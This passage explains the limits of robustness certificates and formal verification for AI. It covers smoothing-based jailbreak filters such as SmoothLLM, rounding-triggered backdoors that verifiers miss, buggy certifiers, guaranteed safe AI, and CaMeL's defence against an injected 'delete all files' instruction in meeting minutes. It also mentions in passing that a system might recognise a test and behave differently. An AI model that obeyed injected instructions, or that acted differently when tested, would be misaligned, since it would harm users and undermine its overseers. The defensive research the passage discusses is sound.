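Like the limits on interval arithmetic, these theorems concern a method of proof, so a small certificate doesn't mean that a classifier is fragile. Smoothing scales to large networks because it uses almost no information about f, but for the same reason its certificates have to allow for the worst possible f. A method that calculates more statistics about f can certify larger radii, but *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* reports that one such method is 100 times slower.

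Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can also tolerate more noise. If a classifier averages each block of 7 by 7 pixels, a 224 by 224 picture with σ = 3.2 becomes a 32 by 32 picture with σ = 0.46, in which some objects may still be recognisable. But results on 32 by 32 pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, are poor. Sun and colleagues' system has a certified accuracy of 8.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which is just enough to cover the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Certified training reached 35.49% at the same ℓ∞ budget.

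### Deleting words instead of adding noise

Bell-curve noise can't be added to words, but smoothing works with other kinds of randomness. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general version whose guarantee depends on how much the random versions of the original input overlap with those of the altered input.

For text, a program can create this overlap by deleting tokens. Suppose it deletes each token of a prompt with 90% probability, runs a filter to classify the remaining text as harmful or harmless, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. If an attacker replaces k tokens, the program deletes all of them with probability 0.9^k, leaving the same text as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most a fraction 1 − 0.9^k of the votes.

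For k = 5, this share is 41%. If the filter flagged 95% of the shortened versions of the original prompt, it will still flag at least 54% after the attack, so the verdict stays the same. For k = 7, the share is 52%, so even a unanimous vote on the original prompt can't guarantee that the verdict will hold. Deleting 99% of the tokens would raise the theoretical limit to 68 replacements, but it would cut a 200-token prompt to about two tokens, which is rarely enough to show what the user wants.

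Other methods replace words with blanks or synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a dictionary of synonyms to certify language models, and notes that smoothing is still much less common for text than for images.

Some certificates for language models cover very long additions, but only at the end of a prompt. For example, a filter could check the full prompt and every version with up to 20 tokens removed from the end, and reject the prompt if it flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a forbidden request, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter will catch the attack if it would have caught the request on its own. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that some certificates of this type can look very large because they mostly reflect the filter's accuracy on the original text. These certificates don't help if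 the attacker words the request in a way the filter misses.

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each of N copies independently has a probability α of not producing a jailbreak, the defence succeeds with probability

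Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and α = 0.8, the probability is about 99%. With α = 0.4 it is 25%, so voting is a worse defence than a single changed copy.

The guarantee therefore depends on α, which an attacker can influence. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, say this rarely holds in practice. They allow a small probability that the attack still works, and estimate from data on known attacks how the success rate falls as more characters change. Their certificate is more realistic, but it is partly a forecast from past attacks. A new attack that works in many different wordings could have a much lower α.

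A budget counted in tokens also leaves out most of what attackers do. Rephrasing a request, translating it or hiding it in a story may change nearly every token, and a web page with hostile instructions can add thousands. A large budget can even be undesirable. "Delete the files" and "Do not delete the files" differ by only two words, and a certificate covering this difference would guarantee that the system treats both instructions the same.

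## What a proof about a model leaves out

A proof about a neural network applies to a mathematical description of the network. That description usually leaves out how the computer rounds numbers, bugs in the program that issues the certificates, and almost all of the system around the model. The proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The system can therefore fail even when every step of the proof is correct.

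### Computers that round

Most verifiers treat the numbers in a network as exact. Computers usually store them in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. Consider this sum:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact answer to 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1. A program that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and works from left to right gets 0, because it rounds the sum back to 16,777,216. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. With 64-bit numbers, the program gets 1 either way.

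Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used errors of this kind against MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to be sound and complete. They took 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs that MIPVerify had proved robust, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched within the budget for the altered version of each image that was closest to getting a different label. Finally, they made tiny random changes to that version, and rounding errors changed the label.

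They tried this on five common ways of computing the same network, which made 320 cases. In 82 of them, the network gave the altered image a different label, although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. A fast method for graphics chips that rounds less accurately than the others accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger budget than necessary does not guarantee robustness, because some networks magnify rounding errors far more than others. The slack in an incomplete verifier does help. CROWN could not prove that any of the darkened digits were robust, so it certified none of them wrongly. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network that CROWN did certify wrongly, and they found adversarial examples for all five ways of computing it.

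### Networks that change with the computer

A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can also be wrong about the network people use. The order in which a computer adds numbers depends on its hardware, its software and how many pictures it processes at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that limits calculated for one order of addition don't always contain the result of another.

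They then hid backdoors in a digit classifier, using sums like the one above as triggers. One version classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another ran on a graphics chip and got 98.11% right when it processed ten pictures at a time, but 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including several based on CROWN. All ten detected the backdoor that depended on the number of pictures, but missed the one that depended on precision and another that only a few unusual orders of addition would trigger. That last backdoor activated in none of the eight computing environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have found it.

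These failures require an attacker who designs the network, which is a realistic threat to anyone who downloads a model with a certificate of robustness. The owner can prevent them by fixing the precision and the order of every addition, and by using a verifier that follows both exactly. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding that order is NP-hard.

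### A certifier with its own proof

The program that issues certificates can also contain ordinary bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in an earlier certifier that relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change.

To exploit one of them, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled the weights in the next. The two changes cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before, but the certifier now calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It certified that the network classified 98.42% of 10,000 test digits correctly and robustly at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified digits.

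Another bug made the certifier declare an answer robust at any budget when every label had the same score, although the slightest change could break the tie. The third bug was a rounding error. When the weights were extremely small, the certifier calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the network's output.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that the new certifier issues a certificate only when its definition of robustness holds. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic never rounds. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test digits, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. But the exact arithmetic was slow. Calculating the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for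 a CIFAR-10 network.

Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that this repair still left a gap, because the network, unlike the certifier, did not use exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates for all three networks the team had originally tested. With 32-bit arithmetic, however, they appeared only at budgets of about two millionths or less. At the usual budgets, a search among the certified test images found none.

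Murray then tampered with the digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every number in its last hidden layer and making the output layer cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1,000,000.01 to 1,000,000, so the network loses small differences that it uses to classify images. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 digits. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the budget that the network labelled differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

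Murray's new certifier solves this by allowing for rounding separately. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.60, and an attacker within the budget could reduce the lead by at most 0.50 in exact arithmetic. The earlier certifier would approve this, but if rounding could take away another 0.15, the new one would not, because 0.50 + 0.15 is more than 0.60.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It also calculated the CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz constants in 19.5 seconds instead of many hours. Allowing for rounding slightly reduced the share of handwritten digits that were both certified and correctly classified, from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the rounding errors in advance brought it back up to 27.52%. The method assumes that the computer follows the standard rules for rounding, which some specialised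 chips and software do not.

### Proving the wrong property

Even a perfect certificate of robustness proves only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. In Tobler and colleagues' tests, 46.12% of CIFAR-10 photographs received a certificate, but only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified. For about one photograph in ten, therefore, the certificate proved that the network would keep giving the wrong answer.

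The budget may also have little to do with what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No convincing real case found |
| The content of a given input | Posting a compromising photograph of a particular person despite a filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
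| A message or function | Spam that still advertises, or malicious software that still works |
| Nothing | Showing a stolen phone's camera anything that might unlock it |

Certificates for small changes best fit the first row, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real case for that row. They looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack and could attack successfully only with an undetectable change. In many cases a subtle change would help the attacker, but an obvious one would work too.

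Researchers often use the example of a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which is easier and works on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind and are missing from some junctions that should have them, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign, however robust its sign classifier is.

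Increasing the budget doesn't solve this, because norms are a poor measure of what people notice. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Most people would hardly notice, but the change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible. A budget of 1 would cover every possible picture, so only a model that gives the same output for all of them would be robust.

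For language models, the property is even harder to write down, because "harmful" has no agreed formal definition. *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing* describes a US government demand that Anthropic make its Fable model "un-jailbreakable" before reopening it to the public. Goertzel calls "un-jailbreakable" a rhetorical notion rather than a technical one, and argues for reducing the risk as far as possible instead. A verifier can't check such a demand until someone defines which outputs would violate it.

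### Bugs around verified software

Conventional software is a useful comparison because engineers have been proving programs correct for much longer than they have been verifying neural networks, and conventional programs tend to have clearer specifications. A compiler, for example, translates a program into processor instructions that should do what the original program does.

CompCert is a compiler for the C language with a machine-checked proof of most of its translation steps. Over three years, researchers tested it and ten other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found bugs in every compiler and reported 325 in total. Six bugs in CompCert silently produced incorrect instructions, and all six were in the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover.

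Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of a processor. The model had no upper limit on a number that the real processor stores in 16 bits, so CompCert sometimes produced numbers that were too large. Another program, the assembler, caught these errors, as CompCert's developers had expected.

Most of the bugs the testers found in other compilers were in the optimisation steps, but they found none in CompCert's verified optimisation steps. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time testing the newest version without finding an incorrect translation. A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* reports that random tests later found that a newer version sometimes stopped with an internal error. This is inconvenient, but less dangerous than an unnoticed wrong translation.

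Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They read the code and tested it for more than eight months, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
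| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request only once |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code, the specifications and the auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. Several of the bugs were serious. One let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request, which made the server return the wrong data to later requests.

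Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol errors in the three prototypes and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed some bugs, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The failures came from false assumptions about the parts the proofs didn't cover.

The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, publish the assumptions behind its proof in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor are correct, as well as 1,200 lines that start the system. It also assumes that the hardware works and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. On some processors, an automatic tool also checks the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

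One of seL4's proofs shows that secrets don't leak through any channel that its model of the hardware includes. The developers know that the model is incomplete. It leaves out timing, for example, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The list of what the proof assumes is useful to an attacker, but also to a defender, who can inspect a few specific assumptions instead of the whole system.

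A verified neural network depends on all of this and more, including an operating system, a maths library, a camera or text input, and a program that acts on its answers. An intruder who can swap two labels after classification, as in Schneier's turtle example, can make the system give wrong answers even if the proof is correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from models to their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three components:

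- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee could be a proof that covers every input, or an upper limit on the chance of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, because testers may miss a failure that a more skilled attacker finds. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

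Suppose a developer wants to prove that a factory robot never hits a worker who is standing still. In the world model, the robot's arm stops within 10 centimetres once it brakes, and the robot always brakes when a worker is 15 centimetres away, so the proof is simple. But if a worn brake needs 20 centimetres to stop the arm, the arm hits the worker, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include a margin for such errors. If the model used a stopping distance of 30 centimetres, the robot would have to brake earlier, and the proof would cover the worn brake. The robot would also stop more often and get less work done. The margin wouldn't help with anything the model left out, such as the arm dropping a heavy part.

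Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for less controlled settings. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use. Even with complete rules, a proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular person's body. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and the critics are puzzled that prominent supporters of the proposal have said so little about them.

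*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology. The speaker says some proposals would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't know what much of human RNA does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. A developer who offered only verified tools would also struggle to compete with generally capable AI.

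Supporters accept many of these criticisms but draw different conclusions. They expect society to face much more powerful attackers over the next decade, which would justify methods that used to cost too much. They also expect AI to write proofs, turn informal requirements into formal ones, and design verified software and hardware. In their view, sceptics have underestimated formal methods before, as when three leading computer scientists argued in 1979 against verifying programs.

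Making proofs easier to produce would answer the objection about effort, but not the one about world models. An AI can't deduce the effects of a new molecule from rules that nobody knows, although it may help scientists discover those rules. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems whose surroundings engineers understand well, such as the factory robot. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that harm is hard to define. They suggest using several specifications at once and letting society decide how much risk is acceptable.

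### Guarantees that don't depend on the model

Another approach is to assume that an attacker can fool the model, and to prove that the system around it will still prevent certain actions. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this for agents that read untrusted material such as emails and web pages.

In CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

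Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in the minutes of a meeting. If an attacker has added "delete all files" to the minutes, the agent deletes nothing, because the program contains no step for deleting files. If the attacker has replaced the address, the program might send the report to the wrong person. But the software records that the address came from the minutes rather than the user, so a rule can require the user to confirm the address.

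*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what an agent may do in general. If a sandbox allows email, an attacker may be able to make the agent send confidential data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL can block that message based on where the data came from, without recognising the attack.

The protection makes the agent moderately less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. Users may also have to confirm more actions.

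CaMeL is a counterexample to the no-defence claim for the actions its rules cover. The model can still misunderstand the user's request, and a false statement on a web page can still end up in a summary. The rules may be too permissive, and the software that enforces them may have weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, whose features make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

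### Proofs written by AI

The effort required has always been one of the main reasons engineers rarely prove software correct. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. By 2026, AI could do much of that work.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the work on rounding errors. They helped develop the theory and run the experiments, wrote proofs for the proof checker Rocq, and programmed the new certifier in Python. One project can't show how much less work verification now takes in general, but with these tools a single researcher produced a new theory, a machine-checked proof of it and a working program.

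Murray didn't have to trust the AI's reasoning in the proofs, because Rocq checks every step. A person still had to check the definitions, the assumptions and the final statements of the theorems. Suppose someone defines a network as robust if its label stays the same for every input at a negative distance from the original input. No such input exists, so every network meets the definition. A proof checker would accept a proof of robustness under this definition, even though the certificate would be worthless.

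The proof also doesn't cover the Python certifier, which is separate from the theory Rocq checked and has no proof of its own. Murray tested it against Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on three networks, and the results of the exact-arithmetic part matched exactly. The older certifier doesn't allow for rounding errors, so Murray had to audit the code that does.
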